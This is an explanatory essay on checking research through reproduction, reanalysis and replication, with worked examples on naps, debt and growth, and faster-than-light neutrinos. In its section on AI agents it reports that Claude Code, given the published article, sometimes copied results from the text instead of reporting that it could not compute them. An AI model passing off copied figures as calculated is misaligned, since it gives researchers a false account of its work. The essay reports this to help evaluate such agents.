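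The next step is to rebuild the software environment, because code that ran on the author's computer often fails on another. The 20% Statistician's *Automatic computational reproducibility checks with Metacheck* (2026) lists common faults, including missing files, file names that no longer match the code, file paths that exist only on the author's machine, and libraries the code never loads. Metacheck is a stand-alone program that checks for these faults without AI. Whoever repairs the code should record each repair. Correcting a file path should not change the result, but a newer version of a statistical package might, for instance if it treats missing answers differently.

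The colleague then runs the program and compares every number the claim depends on with the paper's, starting with the sample size. If the program's output shows 388 students instead of 400, there is little point in investigating the effect size until the missing 12 are explained. If the analysis uses random numbers, the colleague needs to run it several times to see how much the results vary when only those numbers change.

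It helps to decide in advance how close a rerun result must be to the published one to count as reproduced. Miske and colleagues called a claim precisely reproducible if every statistic they checked matched the article, and approximately reproducible if every statistic came within 15% of the published value and any p-value came within 0.05 of the published p-value. A p-value is the probability of a result at least as extreme as the one observed if there were no effect. For the nap study's 0.30, the 15% band runs from 0.255 to 0.345.

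Finally, the colleague has to classify the mismatches. Hu, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *REPRO-BENCH*, use a four-point scale for whole papers. A paper scores 4 if its major findings reproduce fully and 3 if it has only reporting flaws, such as a value of 3.848 that became 3.85 and then 3.9 through double rounding. It scores 2 if the code has minor errors or inconsistencies, and 1 if the major findings do not reproduce. For a single mismatch, the likely cause is more useful than a score:

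| What the colleague finds | Likely cause | What it means for the claim |
|---|---|---|
| The program stops because a file is missing | incomplete materials | nothing yet |
| The program gives 0.304 and the article prints 0.31 | rounding or copying | almost nothing |
| The program uses 388 students and the article reports 400 | another version of the file, or an exclusion that the article omits | unclear until the psychologist explains it |
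| The program scores blank sheets as zero, but the article says they were dropped | coding error | depends on the result after correction |
| The inputs all match, but the program gives 0.20 | misreported result, or a change in the software | the data do not support the published figure, unless the software explains the gap |

Code that fails to run is weak evidence of a mistake in the research. *Author-in-the-loop Agentic Reproducibility Auditing for a Machine Learning Conference* (2026) describes an audit of 36 papers in which 68 of 85 unsuccessful checks gave no good reason to contact the authors. Three of the 48 successful checks did give a good reason, so inspection is still needed after a successful run.

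### What a successful reproduction establishes

If every number matches, the published figures follow from the data and the code. The drilling, a lenient marker or chance could still explain the 0.30. Miske and colleagues add that the original researchers may have run many analyses and reported only the favourable ones. Reproducing the published analysis would not reveal this.

Rerunning the code can also leave mistakes in it undetected. Hu and colleagues cite a 2018 paper by Christensen and Timmins whose code gave the same value, zero, to people identified as white and people identified as "other". Running the code unchanged would have repeated the mistake, but the reproducers found it by reading the code, and the major findings changed significantly once they fixed it. Hu and colleagues also report that a mass reproduction of economics and political science papers found coding errors in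 25% of them, not counting trivial ones such as missing packages.

A colleague can guard against these errors by ignoring the original program and writing a new one from the article's description. *Read the Paper, Write the Code* (Kohler, Zollikofer and colleagues, 2026) treats this as a separate kind of reproduction from rerunning the authors' code. Two people working separately are unlikely to make the same mistake, so a match is stronger evidence that the authors carried out the analysis they described. A mismatch is harder to interpret, because the article may have left out a step or the colleague may have made an error.

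### How often published results reproduce

Miske and colleagues drew a stratified random sample of 600 papers published between 2009 and 2018 in 62 social and behavioural science journals. They obtained the authors' data for 146 papers (24%), and both data and code for 122. Availability varied by field, from 54% in political science to 3% in education, with economics at 39%.

Analysts then tested the papers for which they had the authors' data or could rebuild the dataset from its original sources, such as census records. Center for Open Science's *Large-Scale Collaboration Releases New Findings on Research Credibility* (2026) gives the published results. Of 143 papers tested, 54% reproduced precisely and 74% at least approximately. Success depended heavily on what the analysts had to work with:

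| Materials | Precisely | At least approximately |
|---|---|---|
| Authors' data and code | 77% | 91% |
| Authors' data only | 43% | 73% |
| Data rebuilt from original sources | 11% | 38% |

The middle row comes from the accepted manuscript, whose other percentages differ from the published ones by up to three points. That row covers only about 22 papers, so the 43% has a wide 95% confidence interval, from 25% to 63%.

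An analyst who rebuilds a dataset may end up with slightly different records or clean them differently, so the low rates in the bottom row do not show that most of those papers contain errors. Access to the materials may not explain the whole difference between the rows, since authors who share their code may also be more careful. When analysts had both the data and the code, they could reproduce 63% of the papers with little more effort than running the code, though they often had to adapt something.

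The reproduction rate depends most on the choice of denominator. Miske and colleagues point out that about 72% of the papers tested were reproduced at least approximately, but only 17.5% of the papers sampled were. The lower figure shows how much of this literature an outsider could verify. The higher one is probably closer to how often authors report their numbers accurately, though nobody knows how many of the papers without data would have reproduced.

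Journals' rules may affect whether authors share their data. Authors' data were available for 88% of papers in journals that required data sharing and 16% of those in journals with no policy on data, code or checks. This comparison is exploratory, and the journals differ in other ways. The share of the 62 journals that required data sharing rose from 27% in 2018 to 52% by mid-2025, so more recent papers may reproduce more often. However, the SCORE programme found reproducibility only weakly related to its other measures of credibility, including replicability.

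### When competent analysts disagree

Giving the same data and hypothesis to many analysts who work separately can show how far a result depends on the choice of analysis. FORRT describes a well-known example from 2018, in which Silberzahn and colleagues asked 29 teams whether football referees give more red cards to players with dark skin. The teams' estimated odds ratios ranged from 0.89 to 2.93, where 1 means no difference and 2 means that dark-skinned players have twice the odds of a red card. Twenty teams found a statistically significant positive effect and nine did not.

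Organisers of such projects might choose questions on which they expect disagreement. Aczel, Szaszi, Clelland and colleagues (2026), in *Investigating the analytical robustness of the social and behavioural sciences*, tried to avoid this by taking 100 studies from the SCORE sample. They gave one claim from each study, with the data and the original article, to at least five analysts. Each analyst first tested the claim as they thought best and drew a single conclusion. They then followed instructions, such as which participants to exclude, to calculate one result for comparison with a particular figure in the article. The 457 analysts carried out 504 reanalyses.

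The effect sizes often differed from the original. Only 34% came within 0.05 standard deviations of it, and 57% came within 0.20. A margin of 0.05 is strict, since it is half the standard error of the nap study, but a difference of more than 0.20 would matter in most fields. The conclusions agreed more often. Of the reanalyses, 74% supported the original claim, 24% found no effect or were inconclusive, and 2% found the opposite effect.

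Every analyst reached the original conclusion for 34 of the 100 claims, and a majority did for 80. (The match with the 34% for effect sizes is a coincidence.) If each reanalysis had independently had a 74% chance of agreeing, all five analysts would have reached the original conclusion for only 0.74⁵, or 22%, of the claims. Some claims therefore held up under almost any sensible analysis, while others divided the analysts.

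Nearly half of the conclusions from experiments held up in every reanalysis, compared with less than a third of those from observational studies. One would expect this difference. In the nap experiment, random assignment makes the two groups similar on average, so adjusting for age or health should change little. In a survey comparing habitual nappers with other people, the analyst would have to decide whether to adjust for age, illness, shift work and much else. Conclusions did not hold up better when samples were larger or when analysts had more statistical expertise, though the analysts rated their own expertise and mostly rated it highly.

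Effects also tended to be smaller in the reanalyses, with a median of 0.35 standard deviations compared with 0.43 in the original studies. The original authors may have favoured analyses that gave large effects, or the new analysts may have been unusually cautious.

These figures could overstate or understate how well the original results hold up. Aczel and colleagues dropped papers that had failed a reproduction, and the analysts could see the original analysis, which may have drawn them towards it. But some analysts may have wanted to find something new. Other researchers reviewed the analyses for acceptability, and the disagreement did not seem to come from poor work. Five analysts per claim are too few to show the full range of defensible answers.

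### Fragile conclusions and different questions

A spread of results is evidence against a conclusion only if the analyses address the same question. Suppose again that a third of the psychologist's nappers lay awake. One analyst compares everyone sent to nap with everyone sent to read, and gets 0.30. Another estimates the effect on those who slept. If lying awake has the same effect as reading, the sleepers must have gained 0.30 / (2/3) = 0.45. The second estimate is 50% larger, but it is consistent with the first, which is the effect of sending students to nap rather than the effect of sleep. A university might want to know the effect of sending them.

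Dropping the students in the nap group who stayed awake would create a different problem. Students who fall asleep easily in a strange room may differ from the rest in ways that affect memory, and the reading group would still contain both kinds. This analysis partly undoes the random assignment, so a different result from it would be weak evidence against the original.

AI agents can now produce many examples of both kinds of disagreement. Gao and Xiao (2026), in *When AI Analysts Disagree*, had 150 agents independently test six hypotheses about trading in a fund that tracks the S&P 500 share index. For growth in trading volume, the middle half of the estimates covered a range of 10.7 percentage points a year. Nearly all of the variation, 95%, came from whether an agent counted shares or dollars. Agents that made the same choice hardly disagreed, and the middle half of their estimates covered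 at most 0.25 points. The fund's price rose over the period, so dollar volume grew faster than the number of shares traded.

For a conclusion that is truly fragile, suppose the psychologist had assigned whole sessions of 20 students to nap or read, instead of assigning individuals. Students in the same session share the same heat, noise and instructions, so their scores will tend to be alike. Treating them as 400 independent people understates the standard error. The correction is to multiply it by

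√(1 + (m − 1)ρ),

where m is the number of students in a session and ρ is the correlation between the scores of two students in the same session. With m = 20 and ρ = 0.1, the multiplier is √2.9, or 1.7, and the standard error rises from 0.10 to 0.17. The estimate is still 0.30, but the range of two standard errors now runs from −0.04 to 0.64 and includes zero. The question has not changed, and the evidence for a benefit is much weaker than it looked.

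Gao and Xiao found a similar problem in real papers. Their agents took ten studies from a management journal, reproduced the original estimates in every case, and then ran 1,755 alternative analyses. In one paper, 95% of the valid alternatives kept the direction of the published effect, but only 3% were statistically significant. The decisive choice was whether to calculate standard errors at the level of treatment assignment. The agents rated the paper's own choice invalid. If they were right, the disagreement came from a mistake in the original analysis rather than a choice between equally good methods. Across the ten papers, the effect usually kept its direction but often lost statistical significance.

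Researchers assembling robustness checks should therefore write down the exact effect of interest, discard analyses that the study's design rules out, and compare only those that remain. Discarding bad analyses does not always change the share that support a paper's claim. *An AI-Powered Multiverse Analysis of Empirical Finance Research* (2026) ran 62,409 analyses of 323 finance papers. In 173 of the papers, that share was the same with or without the analyses that involved a questionable choice.

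Sometimes an article doesn't say which effect it is about. In a 2021 reanalysis of the red-card project, Auspurg and Brüderl argued that the teams had interpreted an unclear question in different ways. If so, the spread in their results is weaker evidence of a problem with statistical methods. The spread still counts against the original claim, because a claim that fits several questions with different answers has to be restated before anyone can test it.

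Results can also depend on a few observations. Schwartz, Andrews and Shapiro (2026), in *An LLM Workflow That Reproduces, Improves, and Extends Published Economics Research*, tested 1,908 economics articles by removing one unit at a time. In 963 of them, removing a single unit changed at least one reported estimate by more than 100%. Some of these estimates may have been close to zero, where a small change is a large percentage, so we cannot conclude that half of the articles' main findings are fragile.

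### Reinhart and Rogoff on debt and growth

In *Growth in a Time of Debt* (2010), the economists Carmen Reinhart and Kenneth Rogoff compared growth in 20 advanced economies at different levels of government debt from 1946 to 2009. They reported that growth averaged −0.1% a year when debt exceeded 90% of national income, compared with about 3% when debt was between 60% and 90%. Politicians cited the paper in support of spending cuts.

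Thomas Herndon, Michael Ash and Robert Pollin could not obtain the same figures from the public data. Reinhart and Rogoff then sent Herndon their working spreadsheet, and the three published a critique in 2013. The spreadsheet averaged the growth rates of seven countries with debt above 90%, in the order Greece, Ireland, Italy, Japan, New Zealand, the United Kingdom and the United States:

(2.9 + 2.4 + 1.0 + 0.7 − 7.9 + 2.4 − 2.0) / 7 = −0.1.

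The formula stopped five rows too early, leaving out Australia, Austria, Belgium, Canada and Denmark. Of these, only Belgium affected the average, with growth of 2.6% over 25 high-debt years. The New Zealand figure was also miscopied and should have been −7.6. Correcting both mistakes gives an average of 0.3%. These were plain errors, which Herndon and colleagues found by reproduction. Recalculating the spreadsheet would not have revealed them, because it would have returned −0.1 again.

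The remaining differences came from choices about which years to include and how to weight them. The spreadsheet excluded some early postwar years in which Australia, Canada and New Zealand had high debt. This left New Zealand with a single high-debt year, 1951, when its economy shrank by 7.6%. With the other four years included, its average growth was 2.6%. Reinhart and Rogoff also gave each country equal weight, so that one bad year in New Zealand counted as much as 19 years in Britain. Herndon, Ash and Pollin gave each year equal weight instead.

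| Calculation | Average growth with debt above 90% |
|---|---|
| As published | −0.1% |
| Spreadsheet errors corrected | 0.3% |
| Excluded years restored as well, countries weighted equally | 1.9% |
| Excluded years restored as well, years weighted equally | 2.2% |

How much each change seems to matter depends on the order in which the changes are made. In the table, the exclusions seem to matter much more than the weights, but weighting by years while keeping the exclusions would also raise the average from 0.3% to about 1.9%. Either change greatly reduces the influence of New Zealand in 1951.

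Reinhart and Rogoff accepted the spreadsheet error but defended the rest. They said they had not yet added the missing years to their data when they wrote the paper, and denied choosing years to suit the result. There is a case for their weighting, since consecutive years in one country are not independent, and weighting by years lets Greece, Belgium and Britain dominate. Letting a single year stand for a whole country is much harder to defend. The sharp fall in growth above 90% disappeared under reasonable alternative methods, though growth was still about one percentage point lower there than in the band below.

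None of these calculations shows that debt slows growth, and correcting the spreadsheet does not change that. A recession raises the ratio of debt to national income by shrinking income, so slow growth may cause high debt ratios. The American figure of −2.0% comes from the four years after the Second World War, when the government was cutting military production.

### Reproduction by AI agents

In 2025, Hu and colleagues asked AI agents to score 112 social science papers on the four-point scale. The best existing agent was right 21.4% of the time, which is worse than guessing, and an improved one was right 36.6% of the time. Agents have become far better since then. Alizadeh, Mosleh and colleagues (2026), in *AI Coding Agents Can Reproduce Social Science Findings*, gave two agents the data and code from 54 papers. Anthropic's Claude Code completed 93.4% of the 221 tasks correctly and got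 every task right for 78.0% of the papers. The figures for OpenAI's Codex were 62.1% and 35.8%. Claude Code fixed missing packages and broken file paths without help. The two studies' tests are not directly comparable, however, because Alizadeh and colleagues had already reproduced almost all of their results by hand before testing the agents on them.

Agents can also reproduce results without the original code. Kohler and colleagues gave them only the data and a description of the methods for 48 papers. For the three best agents, 85% to 91% of the coefficients had the same sign as the published ones. Most errors came from gaps in the papers' descriptions, so a failed attempt can show which step a paper left out.

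Such work has also grown in scale. Schwartz and colleagues ran an automated workflow on 4,452 economics papers and flagged discrepancies in 3,460 of the articles or their appendices. That share is not comparable with the failure rate Miske and colleagues found by testing selected claims, because one discrepancy anywhere in a paper was enough to count it. Someone still has to decide which discrepancies matter. Iversen, Nasri and colleagues asked researchers to check 120 problems that an agent had reported in machine learning papers (*Evaluating the evidence trace of NeurIPS 2025 contributions with agentic code auditing*). The researchers judged only 1.7% of them incorrect, and 10% either incorrect or trivial.

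Agents that can see the published results can copy them. Alizadeh and colleagues included ten tasks that were impossible because data or code was missing. Claude Code recognised all of them when it did not have the article, but only 63.3% when it did. In the other cases, it tended to take the numbers from the text instead of reporting that it could not calculate them. Kohler and colleagues saw agents copy results in early trials, so they removed the numbers from the tables, denied the agents access to the article and original code, and checked each program for results that were written in rather than calculated.

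## Collecting new data under the same protocol

A close replication is often the next step, because no reanalysis can rule out a lucky sample. It is the most direct test of whether chance or selective reporting produced the psychologist's 0.30.

### Preparing the repeat

The team needs the original word list, instructions, answer sheets and scoring rules, which published articles often leave out. *How can we make sound replication decisions?* (Davis-Stober, Sarafoglou and colleagues, 2025) describes a project that tried to repeat laboratory studies in cancer biology. Most of the original papers gave too little detail about their methods, which helps explain why teams could not complete many of the repeats. It therefore helps to ask the original researchers for their materials and for the details they think matter. If they approve the procedure beforehand, they will find it harder to object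 afterwards to details such as the lighting in the nap room. FORRT also recommends searching for published comments, reviews and blog posts about the original study, since a critic may already have found an error in it.

Researchers can't copy every feature of a study, and they often don't know which features matter. Davis-Stober and colleagues discuss Feest's argument that scientists who understand an effect poorly cannot tell which variables a direct replication should hold constant. The nap team might match the word list exactly but use a warmer room. It can only copy what is practical and record the rest.

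Before recruiting anyone, the team should register a plan in a public archive. The plan should state the sample size, when recruitment stops, which students the team will exclude, the main analysis, and what result would count against the claim. Without a plan, the team could try several scoring rules and report the one it liked, whether it hoped to confirm the original or debunk it. In a registered replication report, reviewers assess the plan before the study begins, and the journal commits to publishing the study whatever the results.

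The study will still depart from the plan in some ways. A fire alarm may wake the nappers on Tuesday, or 14 students may arrive after the reading has begun. For each deviation, the team should record what the plan said, what happened, who decided how to respond, and whether that person had seen any results. Dropping Tuesday's session before anyone has scored it is much less worrying than dropping it after learning that it showed no benefit.

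Testing both conditions on every day of the study also helps, because the team can then compare the effect across days. In *Internal Replication as a Tool for Evaluating Reproducibility in Preclinical Experiments*, Lazic (2025) makes a similar comparison across three sites, using an experiment on 438 male mice. A drug appeared to affect lifespan overall (p = 0.002), but the effect was zero at one site and large at another, and it varied more across the sites than chance would easily explain (p = 0.024). Results from either of those two sites alone would have been misleading.

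### Why published effects are usually too large

Suppose naps improve recall by only 0.10 standard deviations, or half a word, and 1,000 teams each run the nap study with 200 students per group. Their estimates average 0.10, with a standard error of 0.10. To be statistically significant by the usual standard, an estimate must be at least 1.96 standard errors above zero, which here means 0.196. About 169 teams reach this threshold because they happened to draw favourable samples, and their estimates average 0.25.

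If only those 169 teams publish, the published estimates will average two and a half times the true effect, even if every team worked honestly. If all 169 then repeat their studies and report whatever they find, the new estimates will average 0.10 again. About 92% of the repeats will give a smaller effect than the original, and only 17% will be significant.

Researchers call this the winner's curse. It is worst in small studies, where only an estimate inflated by chance can reach significance. With 2,000 students per group, 89% of the teams would find a significant benefit, and those teams' estimates would average 0.107. The selection can also happen within one laboratory, if a team measures several outcomes and reports only the significant one.

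Real replications show a similar pattern. *Enhancing statistical inference in psychological research via prospective and retrospective design analysis* (2019) cites a large psychology project in which effects, measured as correlations, averaged 0.403 in the original studies and 0.197 in the replications. In a later project on social science experiments, effects in the replications were also about half as large as in the original studies. Selection probably explains only part of the shrinkage, since some replications may have differed from the originals in ways that mattered. Davis-Stober and colleagues cite evidence that psychology studies with registered plans report considerably smaller effects than those without. That comparison is observational, however, and researchers who register their plans may study different questions.

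One should therefore expect a smaller estimate when repeating a study from any literature that favours significant results. The smaller estimate does not by itself suggest misconduct or a difference between the new and old participants.

### How many participants to recruit

The team should first decide on the smallest effect worth detecting. Suppose it decides that a benefit of less than one word, or 0.20 standard deviations, would be too small to matter. It also wants 90% power, meaning a 90% chance of a significant result if the effect is exactly that size. The number of students needed in each group is approximately

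n = 2 × (1.96 + 1.28)² / d²,

where d is the effect in standard deviations, 1.96 comes from the significance threshold and 1.28 from the 90% power. For d = 0.20, this gives 525 students per group. Detecting half a word would take four times as many.

A sample of this size also makes a null result informative. The standard error would be 0.06, so an estimate of 0.02 would have a 95% confidence interval of about −0.10 to 0.14. The team could conclude that any benefit is probably smaller than one word.

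*Power Calculations for Replication Studies* (2020) notes that most replication projects have instead put the original estimate into the formula. For d = 0.30, this gives only 234 students per group. If the winner's curse has doubled the estimate and the true effect is 0.15, a repeat of that size has a 37% chance of a significant result, so it would probably "fail" even though naps work.

The method overstates the power even when nobody has selected the original for significance, because the original estimate has its own standard error. *Power Calculations for Replication Studies* accounts for this error by treating the true effect as uncertain and centred on the estimate. For the nap study, this reduces the chance of a significant repeat from 90% to about 81%. *How Replicable Are Statistically Significant Findings?* (2026) also warns that replication rates will generally fall below the stated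 power, even without publication bias or any manipulation of the analysis.

Some teams try to correct for inflation by reducing the original estimate before calculating the sample size. *The assessment of replicability using the sum of p-values* (2024) mentions reductions of 25% and 50%, and *The assessment of replication success based on relative effect size* (2020) suggests basing the reduction on knowledge of the field and the original study's risk of bias. This is better than using the estimate unchanged, but the sample size still depends on chance error in the original study. Halving the estimate would lead to 525 students per group if the psychologist had found 0.40 and 2,100 if the psychologist had found 0.20, although both estimates are only one standard error from 0.30.

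Data Colada, a blog about research methods, makes this objection and prefers the approach of *Small telescopes* (2015), which calls for 2.5 times the original sample. If there is no effect, a repeat of that size has an 80% chance of showing that any effect is too small for the original study to have detected reliably. For the nap study, this means 500 students per group, close to the 525 above. The rule works less well when the original study was very small. If the psychologist had tested 20 students per group, the rule would call for only 50 per group in the repeat, which would have about a one in six chance of detecting a one-word benefit.

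*How Replicable Are Statistically Significant Findings?* recommends the largest feasible sample or, when a practical decision depends on the result, a sample that balances the value of added precision against its cost. The sample needed to detect the smallest effect worth detecting is still a useful minimum. A team that can afford only 100 students per group should find partners or choose another study to repeat.

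### Two studies that agree on a false result

Suppose the psychologist's building is quiet and naps do not improve memory. The assistant who supervises the nap room also scores the answer sheets, and so knows who napped. When a word is hard to read, the assistant tends to accept it from a napper and reject it from a reader. This adds 1.5 words, or 0.30 standard deviations, to the difference between the groups.

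The original study has 200 students per group and a standard error of 0.10. Its sample slightly favours the nappers by chance, and it finds an effect of 0.33. A second team copies the protocol, including the scoring arrangements, and finds an effect of 0.27.

| | True effect | Biased scoring | Sampling error | Estimate | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 0 | 0.30 | 0.03 | 0.33 | 0.001 |
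| Close replication | 0 | 0.30 | −0.03 | 0.27 | 0.007 |

Both results are wrong, but most readers would call the replication a clear success because both are significant and they differ by 0.06, less than half the standard error of the difference. Averaging them gives 0.30 with a standard error of 0.07, which makes the false effect look better established than either study did alone.

With this bias, a close replication of the same size, such as the second team's, has an 85% chance of finding a significant benefit that does not exist. With 525 students per group, the chance is over 99%, because a bias of one and a half words will almost always look significant in a sample large enough to detect a one-word effect. Registering the plan would not help, because the team would register the biased scoring and then follow it.

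If someone who could not tell which students had napped rescored both sets of sheets, the estimates would fall to about 0.03 and −0.03. A second team that suspected the problem in advance would repeat the bias if it kept the original scoring. If it used only blind scoring and found nothing, it could not tell whether the original result came from biased scoring or from chance. The easiest solution is to score every sheet twice, once in the original way and once blind. FORRT classifies such a study as a close replication with an extension.

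### Neutrinos that seemed to travel faster than light

The same thing happened in physics in 2011. CERN, the particle physics laboratory near Geneva, was sending a beam of neutrinos through the earth to the Gran Sasso laboratory in Italy, 730 km away. Neutrinos are very light particles that pass through rock almost without interacting. Light would cover the distance in about 2.44 milliseconds. On 23 September, CERN (2011) announced that the neutrinos were arriving sooner than light would, according to measurements by the OPERA experiment at Gran Sasso.

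The neutrinos seemed to arrive 60.7 nanoseconds early, with a statistical error of 6.9 and an estimated systematic error of 7.4. (A nanosecond is a billionth of a second, in which light travels 30 cm.) The gap was six times the combined error, so chance was not a plausible explanation. In November, *Measurement of the neutrino velocity with the OPERA detector* (Adam, Agafonova et al., 2011) gave a revised figure of 57.8 nanoseconds, based on 15,223 neutrino events from 2009 to 2011. The researchers knew the distance to within 20 cm, and the German metrology institute had independently checked the link between the clocks at the two ends.

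One weakness was that the physicists didn't know when each neutrino had left within a proton pulse lasting 10,500 nanoseconds, so they had to compare the overall pattern of arrivals with the shape of the pulses. Between 22 October and 6 November 2011, CERN checked this step by sending pulses only 3 nanoseconds long and 524 nanoseconds apart, which let OPERA match each neutrino to its own pulse. OPERA recorded 20 usable neutrinos, which arrived 62.1 ± 3.7 nanoseconds early on average.

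The rerun largely ruled out mistakes in the statistical comparison and distortions due to long pulses. The beam had changed, so strictly speaking it was not a close replication. But it used the same clocks, cables and detector, so it could not expose a fault in any of them. CERN overstated the result when it said that the test "confirms the accuracy of OPERA's timing measurement", although the same statement called for independent measurements.

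The main fault was in an 8.3 km optical fibre that carried the GPS time signal from the surface to OPERA's underground clock. In 2006 and 2007, physicists had found that the signal took 40,996 nanoseconds to get there, and the analysis corrected for this delay. When they measured it again in December 2011, the delay was 73 nanoseconds longer. The fibre was not properly connected, so less light reached the receiver and its electronics took longer to register each pulse. The underground clock was therefore 73 nanoseconds behind, and it recorded every neutrino as arriving too early by the same amount.

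Giacomelli (2013) recalls in *Some Considerations on Neutrinos and on the Measurement of their Velocity* that correcting the delay, by subtracting 73 from 57.8, made the neutrinos appear about 15 nanoseconds late, as if they were heavy particles. There was a second error. The clock's oscillator ran slightly fast, which made neutrinos appear to arrive up to 74 nanoseconds later than they did, depending on when they arrived in the clock's 0.6-second cycle. This had hidden part of the fibre error. With both errors corrected, the main result fell to 6.5 nanoseconds and the short-pulse result to −1.9, both consistent with the speed of light.

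Physicists also dated the fibre fault without using CERN's beam. Agafonova, Antonioli and colleagues (2012), in *Determination of a time-shift in the OPERA set-up*, examined 306 muons, particles from cosmic rays, that had passed through both OPERA and LVD, a detector about 160 metres away. OPERA's timing was off by 73 ± 9 nanoseconds from August 2008 to December 2011, compared with the periods before and after. That period covers all the data from both the original result and the rerun. Giacomelli adds that the offset remained stable even through the 2009 earthquake, which means that OPERA's timing was reliable even though it was wrong.

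Meanwhile, ICARUS, another experiment at Gran Sasso, had timed neutrinos from the same short pulses. It had its own 760-ton liquid-argon detector, its own electronics and a separately calibrated fibre connection to the surface. In *Measurement of the neutrino velocity with the ICARUS detector*, Antonello, Aprili and colleagues (2012) reported in March that the seven neutrinos ICARUS detected had arrived 0.3 nanoseconds early, with a statistical error of 4.9 nanoseconds and a systematic error of 9.0.

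ICARUS's timing was only partly independent of OPERA's, although CERN described it as independent. Both experiments used the same timing equipment at CERN and the same GPS link between the laboratories. If the fault had been in that link, ICARUS would have found the same early arrival. But the shared equipment also made the disagreement easier to interpret, because errors common to both measurements cancel in the difference, as in the four-term model. The gap of about 62 nanoseconds therefore pointed to equipment at Gran Sasso that the two experiments did not share.

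In May 2012 CERN sent short pulses for another two weeks, and four experiments at Gran Sasso measured speeds consistent with that of light. *Precision measurement of the neutrino velocity with the ICARUS detector* (Antonello, Baiboussinov and colleagues, 2012) explains that ICARUS had several additional timing systems by then. OPERA's new figure comes from its paper on the May data, *Measurement of the neutrino velocity with the OPERA detector* (2012). In the table, a positive number means the neutrinos arrived earlier than light would have.

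| Measurement | Early arrival (ns) | Statistical error | Systematic error |
|---|---|---|---|
| OPERA, long pulses, 2009–2011 | 57.8 | 7.8 | +8.3 / −5.9 |
| OPERA, short pulses, autumn 2011 | 62.1 | 3.7 | similar or smaller |
| ICARUS, short pulses, autumn 2011 | 0.3 | 4.9 | 9.0 |
| OPERA, long pulses, corrected | 6.5 | 7.4 | +8.3 / −8.0 |
| OPERA, short pulses, corrected | −1.9 | 3.7 | similar or smaller |
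| ICARUS, May 2012 | 0.1 | 0.7 | 2.4 |
| OPERA, May 2012 | 0.6 | 0.4 | 3.0 |

The systematic error published with the original result was too small because it covered only the uncertainties the physicists knew about. They had allowed about a nanosecond for error in the fibre's delay, but their value was off by 73 nanoseconds.

### When a close replication is worth doing

Despite these examples, close replications are worthwhile for many published findings, because small samples and selective publication make chance a serious rival explanation. A close replication tests that explanation while changing little else, so a failure is harder to blame on a new problem, such as a poor memory test.

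Lazic points out that when a replication fails, scientists often cannot tell whether the original researchers picked their best result, the new team was incompetent, or some uncontrolled condition differed. Good planning narrows these possibilities. For example, the nap team could have every student study some extra words once and others three times. If the students recalled the repeated words no better, something would probably be wrong with the team's testing. If they recalled them better, incompetence would be a less convincing explanation for finding no benefit from naps, though an unrecorded difference between the studies would remain possible.

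FORRT advises running close replications first and changing the protocol later. This order makes sense for small studies with barely significant results, where there may be no effect to investigate further. It made much less sense for OPERA, which had 15,223 events and a gap of six times the combined error. Another three years of data from the same equipment would mainly have tested for a fluke, which was already the least likely explanation, whereas remeasuring one fibre took three days.

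## Testing the same claim with a different protocol

In the earlier example, an assistant's biased scoring produced a false benefit in both nap studies, with a combined estimate of 0.30 standard deviations and a standard error of 0.07. Suppose a third team tests 525 students per group, has them type their answers, and marks the answers with a program that has no record of who napped. The team finds an effect of 0.02 standard deviations, with a standard error of 0.06. The difference between the two estimates is about three times its standard error of 0.09, so chance is an unlikely explanation.

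The team changed more than the marking, so the gap may not come from the assistant, even though that is the most obvious explanation. People who have just woken up may type badly, for example. In the four-term model, subtracting one estimate from the other leaves the difference between the two protocols' biases. A gap of 0.28 could therefore come from a bias of 0.28 in the first protocol or of −0.28 in the new one. If the team had kept the handwritten answers and only hidden the students' conditions from the marker, it would have changed only the part it suspected.

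If the third team had found 0.28 instead, generous marking could no longer explain the benefit. Blind marking would not rule out an effect of expectation, however, because students know whether they have napped, and those who expect a nap to help may try harder on the test.

### Why agreement between unlike protocols counts for more

A simple calculation shows how much it matters whether two protocols could share a flaw. Suppose a reader initially thinks naps are equally likely to help or to do nothing. Suppose also that one protocol in five has a flaw big enough to create a false benefit. To rule out chance errors, assume that the studies are enormous and always detect a real benefit.

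| What the reader learns | Probability of this if naps do nothing | Reader's new probability that naps help |
|---|---|---|
| One study finds a benefit | 0.20 | 83% |
| A second study with the same protocol agrees | 0.20 | 83% |
| A second study agrees, and its protocol had a 60% chance of a flaw if the first had one | 0.12 | 89% |
| A second study agrees, and its flaws are unrelated to the first's | 0.04 | 96% |

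The close replication adds nothing here only because the example leaves out chance, which close replications test well. With 200 students per group, the replication would add a good deal. But no number of further studies under the same protocol could raise the reader's confidence above 83%.

Protocols that look very different can still share a flaw, which can produce the same wrong result in both. A study of faces, run in another building, looks very unlike the original, but if the same assistant marks the tests, any bias in the marking can affect both studies.

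### Drummond and the speed of light

Drummond argued for changing the experiment in 2009, in response to machine learning researchers who wanted authors to publish all their code. In a 2007 paper, 16 researchers had said that sharing the full code would make results easy to reproduce. Drummond replied that it would only make exact reruns easy, and that "one should replicate the result not the experiment".

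Drummond argues that scientists end up accepting an idea rather than an experiment or its result, so a second experiment supports the idea more strongly the more it differs from the first. An exact rerun changes nothing, which makes it the weakest check. It can confirm that the experimenters did what they reported, but Drummond thought fraud too rare to justify the extra work for authors and reviewers.

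Drummond's example is the long dispute over whether light takes time to travel. In the 1670s Ole Rømer noticed that eclipses of Io, one of Jupiter's moons, came at shorter intervals when the earth was approaching Jupiter and at longer intervals when it was moving away. He attributed this to the changing distance the light had to travel. Many astronomers thought it more plausible that the cause was something about Jupiter's orbit or its interaction with its moons.

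In 1729 James Bradley used observations of stars to convince most doubters that light has a finite speed. He was studying parallax, the apparent shift in a star's position as the earth moves, and found shifts that a finite speed of light could explain but parallax could not. Someone running through vertical rain has to tilt an umbrella forwards, and an astronomer on a moving earth has to tilt a telescope for much the same reason. The angle is roughly the earth's speed divided by the speed of light, 30 / 300,000 in kilometres per second, or about 20 seconds of arc. In 1809 Jean-Baptiste Delambre used the eclipses of all Jupiter's known moons to calculate a speed very close to the modern figure.

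Another fifty years of timing Io would have made Rømer's pattern more certain without ruling out the rival explanations for it. Bradley's observations of stars ruled them all out, because nothing about Jupiter's orbit can shift a star's apparent position. Delambre's method was closer to Rømer's. Timing Jupiter's other moons could rule out a peculiarity of Io, but not a peculiarity of Jupiter's orbit.

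The history supports Drummond's conclusion better than it supports the rule that a repeat experiment is more powerful the more it differs from the original. An astronomer could have timed Io from another country with a new telescope and a better clock, changing nearly everything about the experiment, and Jupiter's orbit would still have been a possible explanation.

### What an exact rerun is still good for

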